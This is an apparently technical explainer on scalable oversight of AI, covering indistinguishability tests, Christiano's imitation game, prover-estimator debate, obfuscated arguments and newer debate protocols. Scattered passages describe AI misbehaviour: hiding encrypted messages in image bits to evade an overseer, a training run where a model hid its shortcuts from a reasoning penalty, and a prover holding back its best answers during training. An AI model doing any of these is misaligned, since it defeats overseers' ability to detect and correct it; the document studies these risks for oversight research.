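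Covering every loss also doesn't address the concern behind the self-driving example. The loss in these definitions depends on the action and the outcome but not on the case, so missing a pedestrian counts the same as missing a leaf. To treat them differently, the overseer needs tests or reweightings that pick out pedestrians, and someone has to think to include them. An overseer who discovers a new use can add its tests and resume training, but by then some decisions will already have been based on the untested predictions.

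## Using the overseer's own model as the class

An overseer who can't list every use of an AI's answers may still know which checks they can carry out. They can build the class of tests from their own judgement or from a trusted model, usually one weaker than the AI. Let *M* be either one, treated as a function that takes a question and returns an answer.

### Three versions of the proposal

The simplest version has a single test, the overseer's verdict. *M* reads a case with an outcome and accepts if the outcome looks right. If *M* accepts 90% of real outcomes, the AI passes when *M* also accepts about 90% of the outcomes drawn from the AI's predictions. The AI can therefore pass with many wrong predictions if their errors cancel out in the overall acceptance rate.

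A stronger version uses a finite list of checks. For code changes, the overseer might have *M* judge whether the change handles empty input, whether it matches its description and whether it exposes a password. Errors that cancel in one check may show up in another, but the AI can still pass while making any mistake that the list leaves out.

The strongest version includes every test that a small circuit over *M* can compute. A circuit over *M* is an ordinary circuit with one extra kind of gate, which sends a question to *M* and returns the answer. For a size limit *s*, the class is

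$$\mathcal{C}_s(M) = \{A : \text{a circuit with at most } s \text{ gates, each a logic operation or a call to } M, \text{ computes } A(x, y, p(x))\}.$$

Each call to *M* counts as one gate, however large *M* is, and later calls can depend on earlier answers. Such a circuit is effectively a small program that may call *M* as a subroutine. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use circuits of this kind to analyse debate, where the circuits call the opposing AI.

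To see how much the circuits add, suppose each case is a calculation with 1,000 steps. Half the calculations contain one wrong step, and the AI states a probability of 0.5 that each calculation is correct. *M* does no better than chance on a whole calculation, so its verdict has an advantage of zero, but it judges a single step correctly 99.9% of the time. A circuit can call *M* on every step, compute whether the calculation is correct, and accept if the outcome matches. One call per step is too few, because *M* would wrongly reject at least one step in 63% of the correct calculations. With three calls per step and a majority vote, that figure falls to 0.3% if *M*'s errors are independent, and the test's advantage is just under 0.5.

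| Class | Number of tests | Labels for an audit with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | What the AI must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict alone | 1 | 18,400 | How often *M* approves real outcomes |
| A list of checks | 100 | 41,500 | The acceptance rate of each listed check |
| All programs of up to 1,000 characters that may call *M* | about $2^{8000}$ | 27.7 million | The acceptance rate of every such program |

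The label counts come from the earlier formula for auditing a finished predictor, with a 5% chance of a bad estimate. The size of *M* doesn't affect them, because *M* is the same in every test. But the auditor still has to search the class of programs for a test that the predictor fails, and this search is at least as hard as before because the class includes programs that never call *M*.

### Christiano's imitation game

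The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a forerunner of this idea in a September 2015 essay, now on Arbital as *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. A human and an AI attempt the same task, and a second AI, the evaluator, tries to tell which of them produced each result. Developers train the first AI to fool the evaluator. The first AI never optimises for an effect in the world, which Christiano thought made a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely.

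In everyday use, the AI mostly acts without supervision. Occasionally the system pauses before an action takes effect, and the human chooses an action for the same situation without seeing the AI's choice. The evaluator receives both actions and guesses which is which. It scores 1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one, and the AI gets the opposite score. If the evaluator can do no better than chance, the AI's action is indistinguishable from the human's.

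What the AI learns to match depends on what the evaluator can detect. Christiano's companion essay on Arbital, *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, discusses an earlier method in which the evaluator could use only weighted sums of chosen features. The AI then reproduces every quirk of the human that such a sum can measure. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an evaluator that can judge grammar but not content. Such an evaluator would train the AI only to write grammatical answers.

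Christiano compared the AI's actions with a human's, whereas outcome indistinguishability compares the AI's predictions with real outcomes. An AI that passes his test also matches the human's mistakes, and an AI that is noticeably better than the human fails the test. He hoped to raise the standard by letting the human use AI assistants.

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, he also objected to imitation. A human stacks blocks successfully in three seconds 95% of the time, and the pile collapses the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can imitate the collapse almost perfectly. By many natural measures, the robot imitates the human best by failing every time.

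The choice of tests can reverse this result. If the class contains tests of speed, a robot that always stacks the blocks, but slowly, can be distinguished from the human with an advantage of 1, while one that always fails to stack them can be distinguished with an advantage of only 0.95. If the only test is whether the blocks end up stacked, the advantage falls to 0.05 for the slow robot and stays at 0.95 for the other. Christiano's remedy in the 2015 essay is for the human to do the task in a way that the AI can copy. Here, the human could stack the blocks more slowly.

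### What a pass means

If an AI passes every small circuit over *M*, no check the overseer could build from a limited number of calls to *M* would reveal an error with an advantage above $\varepsilon$. Anyone limited to such checks could treat the AI's probabilities as the true ones, up to an error of $\varepsilon$.

As with plain circuits, a much stronger AI can pass the tests without using its full ability. For yes-or-no claims, suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and each test calls *M* at most ten times. The loop from the regularity lemma then builds a predictor that passes. Each of the loop's 25 rounds adds two copies of a test, so the predictor calls *M* at most 500 times.

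Taylor and colleagues give an example of what such an AI could hide. An AI that generates pictures of cats puts messages to an accomplice in the lowest-order bits of the images, which would otherwise be random. It encrypts the messages with the accomplice's public key. An overseer without the private key can't tell which pictures contain messages, even if the overseer is more intelligent than the AI. Suppose half the pictures contain one, and the AI states a probability of 0.5 for each. The AI could give the right answer every time, so its average error is 0.5, yet no check the overseer could find would have a noticeable advantage.

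If the accomplice uses one key pair throughout, the formal guarantee fails, as in the earlier cipher example, because the class contains a circuit with the private key built in. If the accomplice uses a new key pair for each picture, no small circuit can store all the private keys, so the guarantee holds, provided that calls to *M* don't help to break the encryption.

A circuit that called the AI's own model might do better, because the AI knows where it put the messages. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* proposes a definition of honesty along these lines. It requires that no small circuit over the functions the AI systems can compute be much better than chance at telling a system's correct runs from its incorrect ones. Calling *M* instead gives a guarantee about what the overseer can detect, whatever the AI knows.

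The overseer can also require the AI to provide more evidence. Taylor and colleagues discuss Christiano's suggestion that an AI submit a report with each action, such as a list of the works that a story copies from. The overseer may not be able to find plagiarism unaided, but with the list it only has to compare the story with each work. But Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear what kind of report would expose every form of misbehaviour, including forms nobody has considered.

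### When human verdicts add information

A human overseer may know things about a case that the AI's input leaves out. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, developed a way to test for this. They start with a class *F* of algorithms and use multicalibration to divide the cases into groups within which no algorithm in *F* has much predictive power. If *X* is the case and *Y* its outcome, a group *S* is $\alpha$-indistinguishable when

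$$\big|\mathrm{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)\big| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } f \text{ in } F.$$

They then check whether an expert's prediction, $\hat{Y}$, still varies with the outcome inside the group. If it does, fitting a straight line from the expert's predictions to the outcomes lowers the squared error by $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\hat{Y})^2/\mathrm{Var}(\hat{Y})$, compared with predicting the group's average. The variance of a prediction between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, so this gain is at least $4\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\hat{Y})^2$. No algorithm in *F* can improve on the average by more than $2\alpha$, so the fitted line beats all of them whenever $4\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\hat{Y})^2$ exceeds $2\alpha$.

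Their main experiment used 500 chest X-rays and eight algorithms from a public competition. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. The majority vote of five radiologists supplied the labels, and three other radiologists served as the experts. Overall, the experts did about as well as the algorithms. But for 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), all eight algorithms gave a positive result. In this group, the three radiologists correctly identified 43%, 48% and 19% of the patients without the condition, and 84%, 73% and 93% of those with it.

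These rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, so the algorithms were right about 106 of them. Two of the radiologists were right about 107 and the other about 97. Replacing the algorithms with a radiologist would therefore barely reduce the number of mistakes and might increase it. The benefit comes from combining the two, because 79% of the patients whom the first radiologist called positive had the condition, compared with 49% of those called negative. An AI that received the radiologist's verdict could state a probability of 0.79 or 0.49, instead of 0.72 for everyone.

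Alur and colleagues found a similar pattern for two of four other conditions and had too little data to draw a conclusion about the remaining two. Because radiologists also supplied the labels, some of the agreement may reflect habits that radiologists share.

A second experiment used a much larger class of algorithms. People looked at photographs of groups that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The competing model used 33 features of each photograph, and the researchers trained it so that no decision tree of depth five or less should substantially improve on it. The model was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best-performing set of people, but the human guesses carried information about the outcome at every level of the model's predictions. The researchers couldn't fully verify that no such tree could substantially improve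 on the model.

These results support adding human verdicts to a class of tests. One such test applies only to the 148 patients and accepts when the first radiologist's verdict is "positive" and the patient has the condition. Against an AI that states 0.72 for all of them, the test's advantage within the group equals the covariance, about 0.055. A test built from any of the eight algorithms has zero advantage within the group, because the algorithm gives the same answer for every patient in it. But averaged over all 500 patients, the radiologist's test has an advantage of only 0.016, so a guarantee with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ wouldn't force the AI to improve.

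To make full use of such verdicts, the AI needs either the verdicts themselves or the information behind them. The radiologists in the experiment saw only the X-rays, but a doctor who had examined the patient would know more. A model trained to imitate that doctor from X-rays alone would lack the extra knowledge. Replacing a human overseer with a model therefore saves labour but can remove the information that made the overseer's verdicts worth adding.

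### Training against a known judge

Training an AI against one known judge may teach it to satisfy the judge without becoming more accurate. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a related failure at Google. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but this didn't mean that it took fewer, because the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

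This was a single run, and the penalty was not an indistinguishability test, but the same mechanism applies to such tests. Training changed the text that the penalty depended on more reliably than it changed the behaviour the penalty was meant to prevent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives two further reasons why a human judge may miss the problems that remain. AI systems are likely to make errors that don't resemble human mistakes, and systems that share weights and training data may make correlated errors. A list of checks based on past human mistakes would therefore have gaps, and if copies of one model ran all the checks, each check could have the same gap.

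Part of the problem comes from rewarding the AI for *M*'s approval, which an indistinguishability test doesn't do. If *M* approves 90% of real outcomes but 99% of outcomes drawn from the AI's predictions, *M* distinguishes the two with an advantage of 0.09, and the AI fails. The test therefore catches an AI that has learned to get *M*'s approval more often than real outcomes do, but an AI that matches the 90% rate can still be wrong about many individual cases.

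A richer class of tests leaves fewer places for errors. An AI that passes all small circuits over *M* can't escape one check by moving its errors to where another would find them. Since a developer can't try every circuit, they have to keep finding tests the AI fails and correcting it. Christiano warns that if the evaluator learns only from the AI's latest strategy, the two may cycle indefinitely, with the evaluator losing every time. He suggests training the evaluator against all the AI's earlier strategies and rewarding it for being unpredictable. The correction loop described earlier avoids this problem because each correction brings the predictions closer to the truth, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

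The overseer can also keep some tests out of training and use them only for audits. Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning serves a similar purpose, because it removes one incentive for the model to hide its shortcuts there.

### When the labels are biased

All these replies assume that the labels are right. If *M* or the people it imitates also supply the labels, an AI passes by matching their consistent mistakes, as in the earlier problem with experts.

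For example, suppose half of all claims sound positive, half sound negative, and half of each kind are true. The overseers label 80% of the positive-sounding claims true but only 20% of the others. An AI that correctly states 0.5 for both kinds fails the test that accepts when a claim sounds positive and its label is "true". The test accepts 40% of the labelled cases and 25% of those drawn from the AI's predictions, an advantage of 0.15. An AI that states 0.8 for positive-sounding claims and 0.2 for the others passes. Tests that couldn't detect a claim's tone would have let the correct AI pass too, so enlarging the class makes the problem worse. *M* can easily detect tone, so the small circuits over *M* include the test that penalises the correct AI.

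Charlie Steiner raised this kind of bias in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. In that form of debate, one AI divides a claim into subclaims, another assigns them probabilities, and a human judges the last subclaim. Steiner asked what would happen if people always rated negative-sounding claims as improbable and positive-sounding ones as probable. The second AI could defend itself by predicting the human's ratings, but those ratings might be inconsistent. The first AI could then choose subclaims that forced the second AI either to disagree with the human or to contradict itself.

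Geoffrey Irving accepted Steiner's objection. He replied that debate is a faster way to evaluate a very large computation that relies on human judgement. For debate to be safe, that computation has to be safe even when slightly altered, and training has to produce one of the safe versions. Systematic human bias can violate the first condition, regardless of whether training meets the second. Irving called this a big issue, citing organisations that plan to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, where "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". He left the remedy to further research, adding that some protocols might be robust to certain kinds of systematic error.

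Asking more people helps only with independent errors. Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) models human answers as random draws, so sampling enough of them can reduce noise. If five reviewers each err independently on 20% of claims, their majority is wrong on about 6%, but it is wrong on 20% if they all misjudge the same claims. AISI considers shared errors more realistic, noting that human biases are highly correlated across judges and over time.

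An overseer can reduce the damage where some outcomes can be measured independently, for example by running the code or waiting to see whether a patient recovers. The overseer can then use those measurements as the labels and human verdicts only as tests. The measured outcomes determine how much weight each verdict gets, and in Alur and colleagues' method a verdict that doesn't vary with the outcome gets a weight of zero. But many of the claims an overseer most needs an AI's help with can't be measured independently, and for those the verdict is the only label available.

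## Using the opposing AI as the class: prover-estimator debate

Tests built from an overseer's own model become weaker relative to the AI as the AI improves. The class can instead consist of all tests that a second AI, about as capable as the first, can compute. This choice comes from work on AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. In a debate, two AI systems argue over an answer and narrow the dispute round by round until one small claim remains that a human can judge.

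In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one AI writes a large code change and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces through the function, and the reviewer disputes a step that calls a library, until they disagree only about which version of the library is in use. A human can check that without reading the rest of the code. Debaters need to narrow the dispute like this because an argument that a human could check in full may be too long even for the AI to write out, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains.

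### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

For example, suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes chosen at random. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to find one. A dishonest debater answers "prime", splits the range from 2 to the number's square root into ten parts, and claims of each part that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of these ten claims is false, but neither can tell which. The honest debater has to pick a part, the dishonest one splits it into ten again, and so on. After six rounds, the chance that the honest debater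 has picked the part containing the factor every time is one in a million. If it has missed even once, the human sees a true claim and the dishonest debater wins.

### The protocol round by round

In prover-estimator debate, the first AI, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question and defends its answer. The second AI, the estimator, only states probabilities and doesn't have to find the false claim. The prover gains reward by pointing out errors in those probabilities.

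The prover first gives its answer, and the estimator states a probability that the correct answer is "yes". The protocol draws "yes" or "no" with that probability and pays the prover a small starting reward if the draw matches its answer. Each round then begins with a claim and the probability *p* that the estimator has already given it. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in July 2026, a round has five steps:

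1. The prover declares *p* too low, too high or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into *q* subclaims. An agreed rule, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true", turns the truth values of the subclaims into a verdict on the claim.
3. The estimator gives a probability to each of the $2^q$ combinations of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination with those probabilities and applies the rule, which gives *v* = 1 for true or *v* = 0 for false. The estimator pays the prover *v* − *p* if the prover declared *p* too low, *p* − *v* if it declared *p* too high, and nothing if it declared *p* about right. If the amount is negative, the prover pays the estimator.
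5. The prover picks a subclaim for the next round, which starts from the probability that the estimator's answer in step 3 implies for it.

In the last round, the prover doesn't split the claim. A human judges it, and that judgement supplies *v*.

Suppose the estimator gave a probability of 0.9 to the claim that a function works, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 0.6. A prover that declared 0.9 too high gains 0.3 on average, and one that declared it too low loses 0.3. The protocol multiplies these rewards and penalties by a factor $\rho$ from each round to the next, so the largest ones depend on the human's judgement.

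The payments act as the tests. If the prover's method of choosing subclaims and directions earns a profit on average, the same computation can distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the truth. The class therefore consists of small circuits that can call the prover.

### Why a dishonest prover can't profit

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if the estimator's probabilities pass every test in this class with error $\delta$, the prover's average profit in each round is at most $2\delta$.

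Half of this comes from replacing the combination drawn in step 4 with the subclaims' true values. The payment is a test of the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims, so the replacement changes the average payment by less than $\delta$. With the true values, the rule gives the current claim's true value, and the prover earns the gap between that value and *p* whenever it declares the direction correctly. But *p* comes from the previous round, and choosing a subclaim and a direction is a test of that round's probabilities, so the average gap the prover can find is also less than $\delta$.

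Apart from these small profits, the prover receives only the starting reward. The average starting reward is proportional to the share of questions that the prover answers correctly, plus at most $\delta$. A prover that gives wrong answers therefore loses reward and can't make up the loss by obfuscating.

For example, if one of ten subclaims is false and neither AI can tell which, the estimator states that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be it. This gives every subclaim a probability of 0.9. If the original claim requires all ten to be true, the rule returns "false" whichever one is false, which agrees with an estimator that had given the original claim a probability of 0. Suppose the prover picks a subclaim and declares 0.9 too low. Nine times in ten the subclaim is true, and the prover gains the estimator's error of 0.1. Once in ten it is false, and the prover loses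 0.9, so it gains nothing on average.

If the prover splits the chosen subclaim into ten more, the chance that the error is among them is 0.1. Each is therefore false with probability 0.01, and the estimator assigns each a 0.99 probability of being true. The estimator's error on a true subclaim is now 0.01, and the prover's average gain is again zero.

For this to work, the estimator has to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims. If it treated the first ten subclaims as independent, their probabilities of 0.9 would imply a 35% chance that all ten were true. That would contradict its earlier estimate of 0, and the prover could exploit the difference.

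### What the estimator costs

The proof builds a suitable estimator with online gradient descent. This is the correction loop from the regularity lemma, extended from two outcomes to the $2^q$ combinations of true and false subclaims. The loop starts with equal probability on every combination, and each failed test shifts probability between combinations.

The loop takes on the order of $2^q/\delta^2$ rounds. In each round, it evaluates a test on all $2^q$ combinations, and each test may call the prover *q* times, so the loop makes on the order of $q2^{2q}/\delta^2$ calls. The theorem's bound has another factor of $2^q$ because the estimator has to write out the whole distribution. The table shows both figures for $\delta = 0.1$, with constants set to one and without a factor for the length of the question.

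| Subclaims per round | $q2^{2q}/\delta^2$ | With the whole distribution, $q2^{3q}/\delta^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19,200 | 153,600 |
| 5 | 512,000 | 16 million |
| 10 | 1 billion | 1.1 trillion |

So the theorem is useful only for small *q*. An earlier method, from *Beyond Bernoulli*, scales only linearly with the number of combinations, but also with the logarithm of the number of tests. For neural networks, that logarithm is about as large as the number of weights. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept the faster growth in *q* to avoid any dependence on the number of tests.

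### What an honest prover needs

The protocol must also let an honest prover win, a property called completeness. It requires that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim that may come up, and that its argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$,

$$\Pr[\text{the rule gives the wrong verdict}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon .$$

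The errors may be correlated in any way. Suppose a drug counts as working if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, an opponent has to discredit a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones. So to make the verdict fail for certain, the opponent has to give the supporting studies at least a 25% chance of being wrong on average, and $\rho$ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, discrediting one supporting study overturns the verdict, and $\rho$ is 50. When all *q* subclaims must be true, $\rho$ is *q*.

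The original 2025 version defined stability using each subclaim's conditional probability given the answers to earlier subclaims. Three researchers found and fixed the resulting error in the main theorem, then joined as co-authors. The new definition uses each subclaim's overall probability.

Stability stops a dishonest estimator from spreading a large error thinly over many subclaims. Suppose the prover's answer is correct and the estimator's probability for it is too low by *e*. With *d* rounds of splitting, this saves the estimator $e/\rho^{d+1}$ of the starting reward. In the next round, the estimator must either contradict its earlier probability and lose reward for doing so, or give probabilities that carry the error forward. In the second case, the probability of at least one subclaim is off by $e/\rho$ or more, and the honest prover picks the subclaim with the largest error. The stakes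 also rise by a factor of $\rho$, so postponing the loss doesn't reduce it. The estimator eventually loses at least $e/\rho^d$, which is $\rho$ times what it saved.

An honest prover can therefore guarantee itself a reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$. If the only arguments it can find are unstable, it may lose even though its answer is right. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds without stability, so in such cases the protocol errs towards rejecting true answers.

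Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine the two guarantees in a result about training. They treat debate as a game in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then finds its best response. If the conditions for honest provers hold on nearly all questions, the prover answers more than a fraction $1-5\varepsilon$ of questions correctly at every approximate equilibrium. Developers should see a useful training signal after about $\rho^d$ debates. For an argument that rests on 99 studies, with $\rho = 4$ and three rounds of splitting, that is 64 debates, compared with nearly a million if the opponent picked subclaims at random.

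This result requires a $\delta$ far below 0.1. Suppose each claim has three true subclaims, any two of which are enough, so that $\rho$ is 1.5. With two rounds of splitting and a target of 90% correct answers, $\delta$ has to be about 0.0012. The bound on the estimator's compute is then about a billion calls per round, even with only three subclaims.

### A class that grows with the AI

In prover-estimator debate, the prover's abilities define the class of tests, so the tests get stronger as the prover does. An overseer who instead allows all circuits up to a fixed size has to guess the right size, and a later AI may be too capable for those tests. The theorem assumes no absolute limit on either AI's computing power and requires only that the estimator can use a certain multiple of the prover's. A human judges just one claim per debate, but consistent human errors still distort the results,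 as they do when humans provide labels.

As with the other classes, the guarantee is only an average over questions, and errors that neither AI can locate go undetected. The greater weakness is the assumption that the two sides have similar knowledge. In the example with ten subclaims, a prover that could locate the false one would pick it, declare 0.9 too high and gain 0.9. The theorem prevents this by letting the estimator call the prover's model to find out which subclaim the prover would pick, then lower that subclaim's probability. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, a reader asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones. If the prover is stronger or very different, he expects it to find arguments that the estimator can't defend against, so any such result needs some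 guarantee that the estimator knows what the prover knows.

Experiments suggest that differences in ability matter. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given skill gap, but the success rate fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger. The skill gaps were between the overseer and the system it oversees, so the comparison doesn't directly test a prover that knows more than its estimator.

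The theorem also does not give developers a way to build the estimator. Each step of the gradient descent needs the true answers, which take exponential time to compute, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that the procedure "cannot be run". The procedure serves only to prove that a circuit of moderate size exists. AISI suspects that exponential time is unavoidable in general. Its list of open problems includes proving this and finding natural assumptions under which a fast method exists.

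In practice, developers would have to find the estimator through ordinary training. They would also have to keep retraining it, because the proof constructs a different estimator for each prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several updates to the estimator for every update to the prover, so that the prover always trains against a nearly best response. Even this schedule could fail if the prover holds back its best answers during training to keep developers from reinforcing them. AISI lists this behavior as another open problem.

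### Barnes's objections

Beth Barnes, who ran the 2020 tests with Christiano, praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post but argued that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. An overseer can always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting honest arguments that resemble obfuscated ones, and this protocol rejects them when they are unstable. She therefore called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, "a bit misleading". The revised paper keeps the title, but its abstract describes the protocol as mitigating the problem.

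Barnes contrasts the list of ranges with an argument based on a primality test. A single false step could ruin either argument, so both are unstable. But debaters who understand the mathematics can quickly tell whether a lemma behind the test is correct, while nobody can quickly tell which range contains a factor. She wants a protocol that accepts large, unstable arguments when the debaters would know where to find a flaw, and rejects them otherwise.

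She also objected that stability rules out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. That objection applied to the 2025 definition. The new definition allows such an argument with $\rho = q$, but her objection still holds as a point about efficiency, because the number of debates needed for a training signal then rises to about $q^d$, the number of claims at the bottom of the full argument.

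Irving agreed with her overall assessment. Jacob Pfau asked why the theorem shouldn't count for more. He suggested that researchers who hadn't realised that obfuscation threatens only completeness should change their views significantly. Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem, and that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post.

Much therefore depends on how often honest provers can find stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the claims at the bottom of the argument, because a majority vote can then be correct despite some errors. Barnes thinks counterexamples are easy to find, such as learning to translate a language without any translated examples, though they may be rare. AISI warns that evidence may look independent when it all comes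 from one source. It also expects most real arguments to have at least one unstable point. For example, a prover may restate a question before giving evidence, and a mistake in the restatement invalidates everything after it.

Experiments could help settle this, but Irving considers most of those since 2020 too weak to detect obfuscation. Pfau proposed an experiment in which debaters argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and only they can see the proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about what makes a proof natural, and there may be little independent evidence about that. Barnes wants experiments to show that debate reaches the correct answer very reliably, since a statistically significant improvement over a baseline can still leave many wrong answers.

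### Honesty relative to what the AI can compute

The theorems guarantee correct answers only when the prover can find a stable argument and answer all its subclaims. In practice, nobody will know in advance which questions meet these conditions, and for the others the debate could output anything. AISI therefore suggests aiming for honesty, a weaker property than correctness, so that debate at least returns the model's best guess. AISI's "initial guess" at a definition of honesty, mentioned earlier, is that no small circuit over the debaters' abilities may distinguish an AI's correct runs from its incorrect ones more than about $\varepsilon$ better than chance.

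Suppose two AIs label the earlier 1,000 claims "true" or "false", and the truth of each claim depends on a hidden feature. One AI can't compute the feature, so it guesses and gets about half right. No small circuit over its abilities can tell the right guesses from the wrong ones, so it counts as honest. The other AI can compute the feature but deliberately labels half the claims wrongly. A small circuit over its abilities can compute the feature with one call, compare it with each answer and identify every wrong one, so this AI counts as dishonest. The definition separates two AIs with the same accuracy, which a test limited to the overseer's abilities couldn't do.

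However, an AI that reverses every answer meets the definition trivially, because it has no correct runs for a circuit to tell apart from incorrect ones. One possible fix is to also require that no small circuit over the AI's abilities is much more accurate than the AI's own answers. This would rule out the reversed answers, because a circuit could reverse them again.

The definition is hard to check because it covers everything the AI can compute, but an overseer who calls the model sees only what it actually outputs. An AI that withholds information from its answers may also withhold it when a circuit calls the model.

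### Debate protocols of 2026

The revised prover-estimator protocol still relies on indistinguishability, but *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same stable problems without it. In its protocol, the prover splits a claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. The second AI calculates how sensitive the verdict is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit $\rho$, the prover loses at once. Otherwise the second AI picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that affect the verdict more. The process repeats on that subclaim, and a human judges the last one reached.

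For example, suppose the prover claims that 66 of 99 studies support a conclusion, but most of the 99 don't. At least 17 of the 66 answers must then be false, so a random pick finds a false one about a quarter of the time. Over $d$ rounds of splitting, the chance of catching the prover is at least $1/\rho^d$. With $\rho = 4$ and three rounds, the chance is at least one in 64, so about 190 repetitions are enough to catch a false answer with 95% probability.

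The second AI has to understand how the subclaims combine but never has to judge whether a subclaim is true, so it can know much less than the prover. The guarantee covers each individual question, whatever strategy the prover uses. Barnes's objection also applies here, because an honest prover still has to find a stable argument and answer its subclaims.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. If every split in a *d*-round argument has sensitivity at least $\rho$, then for any checker that asks *m* questions, someone could reverse the correct answer by changing the human judgements, and the checker would detect the change with an advantage of at most $m/\rho^d$. With $\rho = 4$ and three rounds, six questions give an advantage below 0.1. They use indistinguishability to prove a limit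 on what debate can achieve, but their protocol doesn't depend on it.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the flaw. One debater writes down the value of every gate in a computation, and the other points to a gate whose value is wrong. To check a computation of a million gates, the judge reads only about 23 bits: 20 for the gate's location and three for its inputs and output. This limits the human judge's work but doesn't address obfuscation, which arises only when debaters have limited computing power.

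Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two AIs of equal ability, one of them truthful. They use a single prover, and some of their protocols work even if its computing power is unlimited. But they require either that a small share of wrong human answers can't change the result, or that the source of the answers has a simple algebraic structure. If errors in up to 1% of the answers can't change the result, their most efficient protocol for this setting checks on the order of 100 answers. That protocol is secure only against cheating provers with limited computing power.

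*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) limits the debaters' knowledge instead of their computing power. The debaters don't know how the judge decides and have to learn it from verdicts. The paper shows that there can be a winning strategy that the debaters can't learn. In some cases, opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating ones learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

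Learning from debate is also sensitive to a judge's errors. For any constant *d* above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which the best learner makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but every learner makes at least on the order of *dk* mistakes if the judge errs *k* times. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels directly, the error rate eventually falls to about the rate of wrong labels, but with debate it may stay many times higher.

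## Checkers written or strengthened by other AI systems

The proof behind prover-estimator debate builds the estimator with a procedure that nobody can run. In practice, a developer can correct a predictor only after someone finds a test it fails. AI systems can do much of this searching, so the class of tests can start small and grow as an AI auditor finds new failures.

### A class that grows one test at a time

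In each round, the auditor proposes a test, and the overseer estimates the test's advantage on a holdout set of labelled cases that the auditor hasn't seen. If the advantage is above a threshold, the developer corrects the predictor as in the earlier training loop, and the auditor starts again on the new version.

Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, analysed a loop of this kind in which members of the public do the searching in return for a reward. Each submission pairs a rule *g* that picks out a group of cases with a model *h* that does better on that group than the current model. Requiring a better model excludes groups that are just hard to predict, such as photographs of covered faces in face recognition.

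If the group makes up a share $\mu$ of all cases and *h* lowers the average loss within it by $\Delta$, using *h* for those cases lowers the overall loss by $\mu\Delta$. The checker estimates $\mu\Delta$ on the holdout set and accepts the submission if the estimate is at least $3\varepsilon/4$. With enough labels, the estimate is within $\varepsilon/4$ of the true value. Every accepted submission then lowers the overall loss by at least $\varepsilon/2$, and no rejected one would have lowered it by more than $\varepsilon$. Since the loss lies between 0 and 1, the checker can accept at most $2/\varepsilon$ submissions, or 200 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

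When the auditor stops finding failures, the overseer knows, with high probability, that no rejected submission would have improved the model it was tested on by more than $\varepsilon$. The theorem doesn't cover submissions the auditor never made, even very simple ones. It also doesn't guarantee that a rejected submission would fail to improve a later version of the model, because an update that lowers the average loss in one group can raise it in part of that group. To get a guarantee for the final model, the overseer has to rerun every recorded test on it.

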